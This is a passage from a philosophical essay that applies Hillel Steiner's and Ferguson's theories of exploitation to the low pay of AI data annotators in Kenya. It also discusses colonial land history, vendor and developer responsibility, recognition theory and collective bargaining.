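Many annotators work in Kenya, where historians have documented the taking of land in detail. Britain declared a protectorate there in 1895. The colonial government granted land to European settlers under a 1902 ordinance. Under another in 1915, it treated land that Africans occupied as the Crown's and offered settlers leases of up to 999 years. The settlers got much of the best farmland in the highlands. The government confined many Africans to reserves and charged a hut tax, which people often had to earn by working for wages. Officials openly hoped the tax would make them work on the settlers' farms. The officials were trying to lower the wage Africans would accept, and they did it by violating rights that almost any libertarian recognises.

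Kenyans regained some land around independence in 1963, but often by buying it. Families borrowed money for plots in districts from which the colonial government had removed their parents.

Suppose Wanjiku rates chatbot replies in Nairobi for $2 an hour, and that settlers took her great-grandfather's farm in 1915. Many people would say that part of the farm should now be hers. Robert Nozick could agree, because under his theory owners may leave land to their descendants and somebody must put past thefts right. Steiner can't agree so easily, because under his theory her great-grandfather's right to the farm would have ended when he died, even if no settler had ever arrived.

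Wanjiku may have another claim. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Steiner supports lawsuits against people who now benefit from a past injustice, brought by people who would be better off today if it hadn't happened. With the income from the farm, Wanjiku's great-grandfather might have sent his children to school, and they might have found better jobs and done more for their own children. He might also have lost the money in a bad harvest. And without the seizure, his son might have stayed on the farm and married somebody else, in which case Wanjiku wouldn't exist. That makes it hard to say that she would have been better off without the seizure, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

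Wanjiku's claim to an equal share of natural resources avoids these difficulties, because it depends on what people own now. Suppose her neighbour Achieng comes from a part of western Kenya where settlers took little land. If neither woman holds any natural resources, the Global Fund owes them the same amount. For Steiner, colonial history therefore matters less to Wanjiku's wage than one might expect. Landowners around the world who kept the value of their land to themselves would be violating her rights even if nobody had ever seized a farm in Kenya.

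### From a share of land to a wage

Measuring how much the vendor exploits Wanjiku requires putting a value on her share of natural resources. Brown (2016), in *Global equality of resources and the problem of valuation*, argues that the principle of equal shares can't be applied until its supporters can compare different bundles of natural resources. A forest might be worth millions to a timber company and be sacred to the people who live beside it. Steiner would naturally use the market price, since he thinks a thing is worth what people would pay for it. But today's prices depend on what people can afford, and he thinks many of them have money they aren't entitled to. If the Global Fund existed, the forest might sell for much more or much less, so the just value of Wanjiku's share can't be worked out from current land prices.

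Even an exact figure for her share wouldn't settle what she would charge for her work. Suppose she is due $2 a day. A dollar generally matters less to people the more they have, and a simple way to represent this is to assume that a person always wants the same percentage rise in her daily income in return for an hour of work. Then

reservation price = percentage × income from other sources.

If Wanjiku has $4 a day from other sources and wants an hour's work to raise that by 50 per cent, she will accept $2 for the hour. With her share she would have $6 a day and would want $3, which gives the surplus of $1. But if a rise of 20 per cent would satisfy her, her reservation price would be 80 cents without her share and $1.20 with it. She would accept $2 in either case, so she has no complaint on this ground unless the share would have changed the going rate. To find out which percentage is right,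 a researcher would have to ask her how she would behave with money she has never had. She might also spend the share on a course and leave annotation altogether.

The going rate would depend on how many people received their share. If only Wanjiku received hers, she would turn down the $2 job, and the vendor would give it to somebody else at $2. If everyone in Nairobi received a share, far fewer people would work for $2, and the vendor would have to pay more or go without workers. Steiner wants to know what would have happened without the violation. Since landowners owe everyone a share and are failing to pay, it makes sense to imagine that everyone has been paid. But that would also change how much buyers could spend. Investors with a lot of land would have less to spend on AI companies, and people in poor countries would have more to spend, perhaps on chatbots among other things.

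People with something to fall back on can hold out for better pay. If Steiner is right about what everyone is due, then going without it probably lowers the wages of the poorest annotators, though nobody can say by how many dollars per hour. For some of them, this loss may matter more than any theft from a rival bidder.

### If no buyer would pay $3

Even if we accept all the figures behind the $1 surplus, it may not show exploitation. Steiner's original criterion requires that both parties would still make the deal if the values were equal. If Wanjiku had received her due, she wouldn't work for less than $3, so whether she and the vendor would still make a deal depends on the most the vendor would pay.

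| The most the vendor would pay an hour | What happens if she has her due | Verdict on the actual $2 wage under the original criterion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | They agree on a wage between $3 and $5 | Exploitation, by at least $1 |
| $3 | They agree on $3 | Exploitation, by $1 |
| $2.50 | She turns the job down | No exploitation |

At $2.50, removing the injustice would end the deal rather than make it an equal exchange. Any wage high enough for her to accept would be more than the vendor would pay, so the job has no fair wage.

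Steiner's story on The Volokh Conspiracy has this form. He stipulates that nobody would pay more than $90, so if the robber had left him alone, he would have kept the item. Yet he says the buyer exploited him, which contradicts the criterion as he first stated it.

The criterion should probably be dropped. It counts a vendor that pays Wanjiku $2 as an exploiter if the vendor could afford $5, but not if it could afford only $2.50. She does the same work in both cases, and both vendors profit because she lacks the same thing. Under the criterion, a vendor accused of exploitation could defend itself by showing that her labels were worth little more than it paid for them.

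Ferguson found a case in which the four conditions he drew from Steiner's auction fail for this reason. A woman gets $100,000 a year from an investment. She would take a job only if it paid more than $40,000, and nobody offers her that much, so she lives on the dividend. Then a thief steals the investment. The one job she can get is with an employer who usually pays $30,000 for such work. He knows that she needs the money and could not earn even $20,000 anywhere else, so he offers her $20,000, and she accepts.

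The employer gains from the theft, and she is much worse off than she should be. But there is no better deal between them to compare this one with, because without the theft she wouldn't have worked for him or anybody else. Ferguson doesn't think exploitation requires the employer to cut his usual rate after learning of her trouble. An employer who had always paid everyone $20,000 would raise the same problem.

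Ferguson's solution is to look at what the theft did to her options. Her preferences stay the same throughout. She would always rather have the dividend and no job than a salary of $20,000 and no dividend, but the thief has made the better option impossible. His revised conditions, again for a voluntary two-way transfer, are these:

1. As in the original conditions, the deal's history includes an uncorrected violation of a property right.
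2. The violation took away at least one of the worker's options.
3. The worker prefers an option she lost to the best one she has left.
4. The buyer does better by his own selfish preferences because she lost it. If the buyer has lost options in the same way, he must gain more from her loss than she gains from his.

The word "selfish" in the last condition excludes a buyer whose only gain is the pleasure of dealing with someone who has been robbed. Ferguson finds this buyer's tastes odd, perhaps immoral, but wouldn't call him an exploiter. The comparison of gains covers cases in which thieves have robbed both sides. If the two losses cancel out, neither side exploits the other.

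The vendor exploits Wanjiku under the conditions drawn from Steiner's auction only if it would have paid at least $3, but under the revised conditions it exploits her whatever its limit was, even if it could never have paid more than $2.50. With her share, she could have kept her afternoon free and had $2 more to live on. Because she doesn't have it, her best option is to spend the afternoon ranking replies, which gives the vendor labels it wouldn't otherwise have got from her.

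But the revised conditions don't include a price, so they can't measure how much she is exploited. Steiner's answer of $1 is the difference between her wage and the lowest wage she would have accepted if she had received her due. If the most the vendor would pay is $2.50, nobody would have paid her that dollar. Paying it now wouldn't give her what she should have had, because she would still lack her share and would still have spent the afternoon at work.

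Removing the price from the test also makes it count some cases that don't look like exploitation. Suppose somebody steals Leila's concert ticket. With nothing else to do that evening, she logs in and checks geology questions at her usual $80 an hour. The theft removed an option she preferred, and the vendor gains a few hours of her time as a result. All four conditions hold, yet it is hard to believe that the vendor exploits her that evening if it pays her the full value of her work, as it did the evening before.

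The definition Ferguson finally defends in his thesis is stricter. The violation must weaken the worker's bargaining power, so that she gets less from the deal than she otherwise would. If the vendor pays every geophysicist $80 and never negotiates, the stolen ticket arguably hasn't done this to Leila. Wanjiku's bargaining position is plainly weaker without her share, but if the vendor would have walked away at $2.51, it is again unclear what better deal a stronger position would have got her. The stricter definition seems to bring back part of the problem the revised conditions solved.

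Ferguson has since moved further from Steiner. His 2025 paper *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that morally valid consent overrides the wrong of an unfair distribution. On this view, if Wanjiku's consent is valid, the vendor doesn't wrong her just by gaining more than its fair share. Steiner could reply that she agreed to the wage but never to live without her due. That is true, but she could make the same complaint to the landowners, who took far more from her than the vendor did.

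### What developers would do if labels cost more

So far the vendor's limit has been a single number, but a real developer needs many kinds of labels and would pay more for some than for others. Suppose a developer hires annotators directly at $2 an hour for the three tasks below, and that none of them would work for less than $3 an hour if they had received what they were owed.

| Task | Value of an hour of it to the developer | Cost of AI labels that would do as well | What the developer does at $3 |
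|---|---|---|---|
| Judging replies in Swahili | $10 | No AI is good enough | Keeps paying annotators |
| Ranking replies in English | $4 | $2.80 for the same amount of work | Switches to AI |
| Checking finished labels a second time | $2.50 | No AI is good enough | Stops doing it |

Under Steiner's original criterion, the developer exploits only the people who judge Swahili replies. If an annotator judged Swahili replies in the morning and switched to the other task in the afternoon at the same wage, the developer would exploit her only in the morning under that criterion, but all day under Ferguson's revised conditions.

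Developers can replace some annotators with AI. In the simplest method, a model reads two replies and picks the better one, as an annotator would. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) puts the cost of a ChatGPT label at less than a third of a cent. An annotator who earns $2 an hour and produces a label every minute costs more than three cents a label.

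This gap makes the difference between $2 and $3 less important than it looks. If AI labels were just as good for a task, a developer paying people $2 would already have a strong reason to switch. A developer that still pays people presumably wants something it can't get from a model, and it might keep paying for that at $3. A higher wage would mostly affect tasks that AI does slightly worse, where a developer has to decide how much the difference in quality is worth.

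A developer can also use AI for most of the work and keep people for the rest. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had a model make the first choice between replies. They then used a reward model's scores to find choices that were probably wrong, and had people correct those. On two standard human preference datasets, they matched the results of full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the human effort.

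If a developer could do the same with ordinary preference rating, 100 hours of work at $2 an hour would shrink to about seven. It could then pay the annotators who did those seven hours up to $28 an hour and still spend less than $200. They could easily get $3, so by the original criterion the developer would be exploiting them at $2. For the other 93 hours there would be no deal at equal value, because the developer wouldn't need anyone to do them. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since the hard cases take longer and the AI labels aren't free.

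Companies' recent decisions give mixed evidence on whether automation is replacing annotators. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Internal documents the magazine had seen suggested that the company was using annotators' ratings to train a system to rate replies automatically. The same month, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed at least 500 annotators, about a third of its annotation team. But xAI said it was expanding its team of specialists, so it was at least partly replacing people with other people. Annotators in Nairobi still had work in early 2026, when Koebler met them, and vendors were advertising thousands of rates for new work that December.

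None of these companies was reacting to annotators who had received their due and could afford to refuse. Google's decision to move its work away from Appen, about a year after Appen's American annotators won their pay rise, may be the closest thing to a test, though Google may have had unrelated reasons. If everyone had their due, a developer facing higher pay would find it harder to switch to cheaper annotators, because people elsewhere could also hold out for more. Using AI would then be the more tempting alternative.

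For simple labelling, a developer would probably buy a good deal less human work at $3 than at $2. In the imagined case, this might not hurt annotators as it normally would, because those who lost the work would have their share of the world's resources and would have turned down $2 anyway. If a developer raised its pay to $3 today and then replaced half its annotators, the ones it replaced would lose their jobs without having that share.

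The price of AI labels also depends on what annotators earned in the past. Developers trained the models that now rate replies partly on choices made by people, some of whom were paid very little. If those people had been able to hold out for $3, the choices would have cost more, and developers might have bought fewer of them. AI labels might then have arrived later or been worse. The $2.80 in the table, at which the developer stops needing people to rank English replies, could be lower than it would have been if annotators had always received their due.

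## Which company is the exploiter, and what it would owe

The developer in that example hired annotators directly, so no other company could profit from their low wages. Most annotators sign with a vendor instead, and the developer pays the vendor for their work. When a rights violation lowers an annotator's wage, either company may end up with the money she loses.

### Where the $3 goes

The annotator in the earlier example ranks replies for $2 an hour because thieves ruined a second vendor that would have paid her $5. Suppose that vendor would have hired so many people that every other vendor in her city would have had to match its rate. Suppose also that each hour of annotation costs a vendor $4 on top of the wage, for supervisors, computers and rent, and that the developer would pay a vendor up to $9 for that hour.

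| Dollars an hour | No theft | Theft, one vendor left | Theft, several vendors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the vendor | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vendor's other costs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Annotator's wage | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Vendor's profit | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If her present vendor is the only one left, it can go on charging $9 and keep the $3. If several are left, they compete for the developer's contract. Many people in the city will work for $2, so a vendor can charge less than $9 and still make a profit. The vendors undercut each other until the price reaches $6, which only just covers their costs, and the developer saves the $3. If developers compete equally hard for customers, some of the saving may go to their chatbots' users.

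Real markets probably lie in between. A vendor that gets nearly half its revenue from one client can hardly refuse when that client asks for a lower price. A vendor can refuse more easily if its annotators speak a language that few other vendors can supply. A court would have to see a particular vendor's accounts to find out how much of the $3 the vendor keeps.

Competition between vendors complicates Steiner's test. When several vendors are left, the annotator's vendor makes no profit at $2 an hour, and it would do just as well if every vendor had to pay $5. Ferguson's conditions, drawn from Steiner's auction, require the buyer to prefer the actual deal, so this vendor doesn't count as her exploiter. The developer prefers the actual arrangement but has no deal with her. On a strict reading, then, nobody exploits her, although she loses $3 an hour. If we compare only the two wages, as Steiner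 usually does, the vendor exploits her by $3 an hour but keeps none of it.

### Whether the developer needs a contract with her

A developer could defend itself by saying that it bought labels from a company, at a price both accepted, and never dealt with the annotator. The strength of this defence depends on what the vendor does. Someone who sends an assistant to bid at an auction is still the buyer. In the same way, when annotators reach Microsoft's own task system through Clickworker, it seems reasonable to treat Clickworker as a go-between in a single transfer between the annotator and Microsoft. Sama, by contrast, hires, trains and supervises annotators and sells their work under its own contracts, so there are two transfers, and the developer is a party to only one.

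Even then, the developer may exploit the vendor. With several vendors left, each charges $6 for an hour of labelling that would have cost $9 without the theft. By Steiner's comparison of prices, the developer exploits the vendor by $3 and the vendor exploits the annotator by $3. We shouldn't add these together, because the annotator has lost only $3, all of which the vendor has passed on to the developer.

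A vendor can also exploit its annotators and still lose overall. Steiner's remark on The Volokh Conspiracy that "exploitations compound" applies to companies as well as to people. Suppose thieves rob a second developer that would have paid the vendor $12 an hour, so the vendor sells to its existing client for $9. At $12, the vendor would have raised its annotators' pay from $2 to $3 an hour to recruit more of them. The client therefore exploits the vendor by $3 an hour, and the vendor exploits each annotator by $1. Because the vendor loses $3 in revenue and saves only $1 in pay, the robbery leaves it $2 an hour worse off.

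The economist John Roemer avoids the question of which company is responsible by defining exploitation between groups. On his theory, annotators might belong to a group that would be better off if people had started with a just share of property, while the companies' owners belong to a group that would be worse off, so nobody would have to trace the $3. But *Are we all exploiters?* (Ferguson 2020) raises two problems. First, people who pick rags for a living belong to the exploited group as much as sweatshop workers do, so the theory can't explain what is distinctive about sweatshops. Second, we can blame a group only if its members can act together, which competing companies can hardly do.

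### Exploiting someone without knowing it

A developer several contracts away from an annotator may never have heard of the theft that keeps her wage down. Steiner's 2018 argument that people can exploit others without intending to uses his auction in which a robbed bidder would have paid $100 and the item sells for $75. Given his definition of exploitation, the conclusion follows in four steps:

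1. A buyer exploits a seller if she accepts less from him than she would have got without a rights violation.
2. The robbery lowers the price to $75 whether or not the buyer has heard of it.
3. The seller therefore loses the same amount, because of the same injustice, whatever the buyer knows or intends.
4. So a buyer can exploit a seller without knowing it or intending to.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first step, which describes exploitation by its effect on the seller. Many people think of exploitation as something a person does, and "taking advantage" of someone sounds deliberate. Steiner could reply that people commit other injustices by accident. Someone who misreads a map and builds a fence a metre inside a neighbour's garden has still occupied the neighbour's land and should move the fence.

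The comparison is imperfect because the fence-builder could have checked the boundary, while the buyer at the auction had no record of what the robbed bidder would have paid. It is hard to say what the buyer should have done differently, except perhaps offer more than anyone was asking.

### If nearly everyone is an exploiter

When Steiner's first paper on exploitation appeared in 1984, Steven Walt pointed out that hardly any property has a history free of rights violations. If a past violation is enough to make an unequal deal exploitative, then most unequal deals are exploitative. Walt found this implausible. He thought exploitation unquestionably exists, but he doubted that it is everywhere.

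Ferguson separates two problems. The first, which he calls the scope problem, is that if almost every deal is exploitative, there is little point in singling out sweatshops, or annotation contracts, for criticism. The second, the blame problem, is that we normally think exploiters deserve blame, but people often can't tell which side of a deal past injustice has favoured. His example is a bus ticket, whose price may be unfair to him or to the bus company.

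Steiner could accept that exploitation is everywhere. Peter Singer has argued that rich people act wrongly by doing so little for the poor. His argument applies to millions of rich people, but that doesn't make it weaker. Ferguson considers this comparison and replies that we know roughly who is rich and who is poor, but we often don't know who exploits whom.

That reply is less persuasive for annotation than for bus fares. If everyone is entitled to an equal share of the world's natural resources, an annotator in Nairobi who owns no land has almost certainly received less than her share. Many investors in AI companies have probably received more than theirs. We have some reason to think this inequality lowers her wage, but we can't calculate by how much. The case of Leila, the specialist paid $80 an hour, is more like the bus fare case.

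Ferguson doubts that the size of workers' losses can explain the special complaint against sweatshops, since other poor people in the same country may lose as much or be more vulnerable. The same doubt applies to the claim that annotators stand out because they lose more than most people. An annotator in Nairobi may well be better off than someone who sells fruit at the roadside.

### A developer that has read the reports

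Ferguson's solution is to add a second requirement. On his two-factor account, one party exploits another if it gains unfairly from her and either believes that its gains wrong her or is to blame for not realising that they do. Without this second factor, an unfair gain is still a wrong, but it isn't exploitation.

In his 2013 thesis, Ferguson had set a stricter requirement, that an exploiter must correctly believe that all the other conditions of exploitation hold. By 2020 he had found cases that such strict requirements would miss. In one, a company opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons and foresees that it will be able to pay the staff unfairly little. It doesn't intend to underpay anyone, but it is surely to blame for doing so. In another, a man believes that he is dominating someone and that this wrongs her, but he holds a mistaken theory on which the price is fair. He too seems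 blameworthy, so Ferguson requires only that the exploiter believe, for whatever reason, that the gains wrong the other person.

The shop resembles a developer that chooses a vendor for its speed or language skills and foresees that the annotators will be underpaid. Suppose a developer learns from a report that its vendor pays wages of $2 because thieves ruined a competitor that would have paid $5. The table is based on the assumption that a developer can exploit an annotator through a vendor.

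| What the developer does | Does it gain the $3? | Steiner's verdict | Ferguson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report, believes it is wronging the annotators and goes on paying $6 | Yes | Exploits them | Exploits them |
| Leaves the report unopened for fear of what is in it, and pays $6 | Yes | Exploits them | Exploits them |
| Never gets the report, has no reason to suspect anything and pays $6 | Yes | Exploits them | Gains unfairly but doesn't exploit them |
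| Reads the report and pays $9, but the vendor keeps the $3 | No | Doesn't exploit them | Doesn't exploit them |

The developer in the last row may still deserve criticism, because it knows what its vendor is doing and keeps buying from it. But the developer gains nothing from the low wage, so it does not meet the first condition of the two-factor account. It would have to be criticized for something other than exploitation, such as complicity.

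Most real reports are less helpful than this one because they describe pay, hours and working conditions but seldom explain what kept the wage down. A manager could read that annotators earn $2 an hour, check that this is above the local average and sincerely conclude that nobody has wronged them. Whether the company is to blame for its mistake depends on how carefully it investigated. Ferguson discusses a slave owner who has doubts, studies the question and finds only books that defend slavery. If he isn't to blame for his ignorance, he doesn't exploit his slaves on the two-factor account, though he still wrongs them. Ferguson largely accepts this result and adds that such people must have been extremely rare.

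It is also unclear when a company, rather than one of its employees, believes something. A researcher at the developer might have read every article about the vendor while the purchasing department has read none. It seems fair to hold the company responsible if it employs someone to vet suppliers and tells them to look only at price and data security.

Steiner could object that the two-factor account makes an annotator's complaint depend on what somebody else knows. If an unaware purchasing manager retires and a well-informed one takes over, the annotators become exploited overnight, even though their work and pay haven't changed. Steiner seems right about what the annotators have lost, and Ferguson seems right about whom to blame. Since Ferguson agrees that the unaware developer gains unfairly, the two needn't disagree about whether it should pay the money back.

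### Hidden and disrespected workers

Paying an annotator $5 might not satisfy her. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, complains that others treat annotation as an entry-level job or a step toward something else, though people have been doing it for about ten years. She says it isn't treated as a "real" job, and that most people have been led to believe AI does the work on its own.

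In *Making AI work* (Constellations, 2026), Waelen and Deranty use the German philosopher Axel Honneth's theory of recognition to try to explain what is wrong with such treatment. Honneth holds that people can have a healthy relationship with themselves only if others recognise them, through love from those close to them, respect as holders of equal rights, and esteem for what they contribute to society. People who are denied recognition suffer an injustice, and Honneth thinks that this experience drives many social conflicts.

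Waelen and Deranty argue that the harms along AI's whole production chain, from insecure work to unequal power, are forms of misrecognition. Companies and the public fail to recognise people as workers and as inhabitants of the poorer countries where most of humanity lives. Much of the work is hidden from the public, and workers who see only a small part of the chain may not know what they are contributing to. The article borrows Max Horkheimer's 1930 image of society as a skyscraper with capitalists at the top and a slaughterhouse in the basement. Waelen and Deranty accept that AI work can also be criticised as exploitation, but they think recognition captures a wider range of wrongs, because some have social, cultural and geopolitical causes as well as economic ones.

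Annotators and moderators themselves make similar complaints. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) also draws on Honneth. Five of its eight researchers are university graduates who belong to the African Content Moderators Union. The team found 17 large firms doing data work across 43 African countries, mainly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers they surveyed reported short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. The union helped write the questions with its campaigns in mind, so the survey is better evidence of what organised workers object to than of how common each problem is. According to the paper, these workers want others to recognise their skills and qualifications, partly because they expect better conditions to follow, and they don't reject the work itself.

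On Honneth's theory, an annotator could have this complaint even if she earned the full $5 and so nobody exploited her under Steiner's test. For example, her contract might forbid her to tell anyone what she does while the developer advertises its chatbot as the work of machines alone.

Steiner could reply that an annotator whose work is hidden need not be complaining about exploitation, since the same developer could hide the work of a volunteer who never wanted pay. He could add that no one has a right to another person's esteem. A company can owe an annotator money or the truth about her contract, but not the public's admiration, which it can't give. A liberal who is neutral about the good life also has no agreed way to rank the esteem that different jobs deserve. Some annotators, especially those who label pornography, may prefer to be anonymous.

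Steiner's replies convincingly defend his definition, but they leave out one way esteem affects pay. If clients and the public think annotation takes no skill, annotators will find it harder to charge for their skill. An annotator might then earn $2 an hour instead of the $4 she would have earned if people understood the work. A low opinion of a job violates nobody's rights, so Steiner's surplus is zero, but critics who use Honneth's theory can say misrecognition has cost her $2 an hour.

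Other philosophers include disrespect in the definition of exploitation. Susser argues in *Exploitation in the Platform Age* that taking advantage of people is wrong if it is either unfair or degrading. He draws on Allen Wood, who thinks it degrades people to treat their weaknesses as opportunities for gain. On this view, a vendor that sets Joyce's pay by working out how desperate she is exploits her even if no earlier injustice made her poor. Ferguson tests a related claim with a variation on Vrousalis's pit. If the rescuer asks only a fair price for pulling the man out, it is hard to see how the rescuer exploits him, even though the man is completely at his mercy. That suggests the original example looks like exploitation mainly because the price is unfair, but it doesn't show that a rescuer who asks a fair price treats the man with respect.

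### What the exploiter would owe

If the annotator has worked 1,000 hours at $2 an hour when she would otherwise have earned $5, she has lost $3,000. The thieves should pay first, since only they committed a crime. If they have disappeared or have no money, she could sue those who now benefit from the past injustice, because Steiner supports such lawsuits.

Such a lawsuit should target whoever kept the money, whether or not they signed her contract. If her vendor kept the $3 an hour, the vendor should pay. If competition passed the money on to the developer, the developer is the better target, because the vendor never kept it. She shouldn't get $3,000 from each of them, since she lost it only once. If the saving went to millions of chatbot users through lower prices, there may be nobody worth suing.

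A more radical idea is that the developer doesn't rightfully own the model itself. A contributor to the symposium on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, citing Steiner's 1984 paper, writes that "things made from exploited labour don't morally belong to exploiters". The contributor bases this on the conviction that slave owners don't rightly own what their slaves make, but calls the step from slavery to exploitation complex.

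This step is difficult to take for annotation. Unlike a slave, the annotator agreed to sell her labour, and Steiner says exploited people don't own what their exploiters gain. A model also depends on the work of engineers and on many thousands of ratings, some bought at a fair price. Even someone who accepted the principle would probably have to convert the annotator's share of the model into money, and $3,000 seems a more defensible figure than any fraction of the model's value.

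### Pay floors, unions and the neutral state

A government could try to prevent the loss by setting a minimum rate of $5 an hour. In the example, this would work well because neither company would have a reason to end the work. If the vendor had been keeping the $3, it would have to pay that money to the annotator. If the developer had been saving the $3, the price of an hour would rise from $6 back to $9, which the developer is willing to pay.

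Steiner rejected such intervention in 2013 because he thought a liberal state shouldn't engage in legal moralism, the use of law to enforce one view of what is good or decent. An annotator and a vendor who agree on $2 are both disposing of what they own, and the state would be overruling them because it disapproved of their bargain. Going by the rest of his theory, the state should instead correct people's endowments, through compensation for past wrongs and the Global Fund, so that the annotator could refuse $2 herself.

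A minimum rate also applies to deals that the theft didn't affect. Suppose another developer would pay only $7 for an hour of simpler work. A vendor with $4 an hour in other costs could pay annotators up to $3, so a $5 minimum would end those jobs.

The main weakness of Steiner's alternative is that no state has adopted it. Without a Global Fund or a successful lawsuit, his annotator still earns $2. He seems to understand why governments regulate in the meantime. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he says many politicians mistakenly see regulation as a way to offset great inequality. He doesn't expect them to relax it much until states redress past injustices and properly tax land and inheritance.

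The Data Labelers Association is already campaigning on pay and confidentiality agreements, and it also wants better benefits and mental health services, Koebler reports. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events so far, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories.

In late November more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, which aims to connect such groups across countries. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the workers' wish for visibility and recognition. An American worker complained that people wrongly assume data workers are poorly educated. Milagros Miceli of the DAIR Institute, a research group that helped set up the network, said workers could use it to fight together for the pay, protection and respect they deserve.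 The network plans to offer training and support people in labour disputes, and may hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

Steiner's liberal has no objection to most of this. Annotators may agree not to work for less than $5, just as vendors may agree not to hire each other's staff. They own their labour and can refuse to sell it for any reason, including solidarity. They could even hold out for $6 without exploiting anyone, as Leila could when she raised her price because nobody else had her skills. Disagreement begins when the law compels a company to negotiate. Data Workers United cites the works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany as models. There, the law requires employers to consult an elected council on many decisions. A strict libertarian would say this takes away part of the employer's right to decide whom to deal with.

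Collective bargaining also suits recognition theorists better than a payment from the Global Fund would. Annotators who negotiate can ask for counselling, or for permission to describe their job on a CV, and the company has to treat them as people whose views count. Steiner's redress would help indirectly, since an annotator with money of her own can refuse a contract that demands silence, but it would not make the public aware that she exists.

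Bargaining with a vendor may not gain annotators much if the developer can take its business to another city. In the market with several vendors, one that agreed to pay its annotators $5 an hour would need to charge the developer $9, while its competitors still charged $6. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* lists unclear outsourcing practices and weak regulation of platforms among the obstacles to organising. Confidentiality agreements are another, because annotators can't easily compare contracts they aren't allowed to discuss.

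The developer can remove this obstacle without any new law. Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when a third party intervenes, particularly a client that demands changes. A developer could write a $5 minimum into its contracts with every vendor and check payslips to make sure subcontractors pay it. Vendors could then no longer win its business by cutting wages. Steiner's liberal would not object, because a company may choose the terms on which it spends its own money. In the example, this would cost the developer $3 an hour, the amount it had been saving because of the theft.
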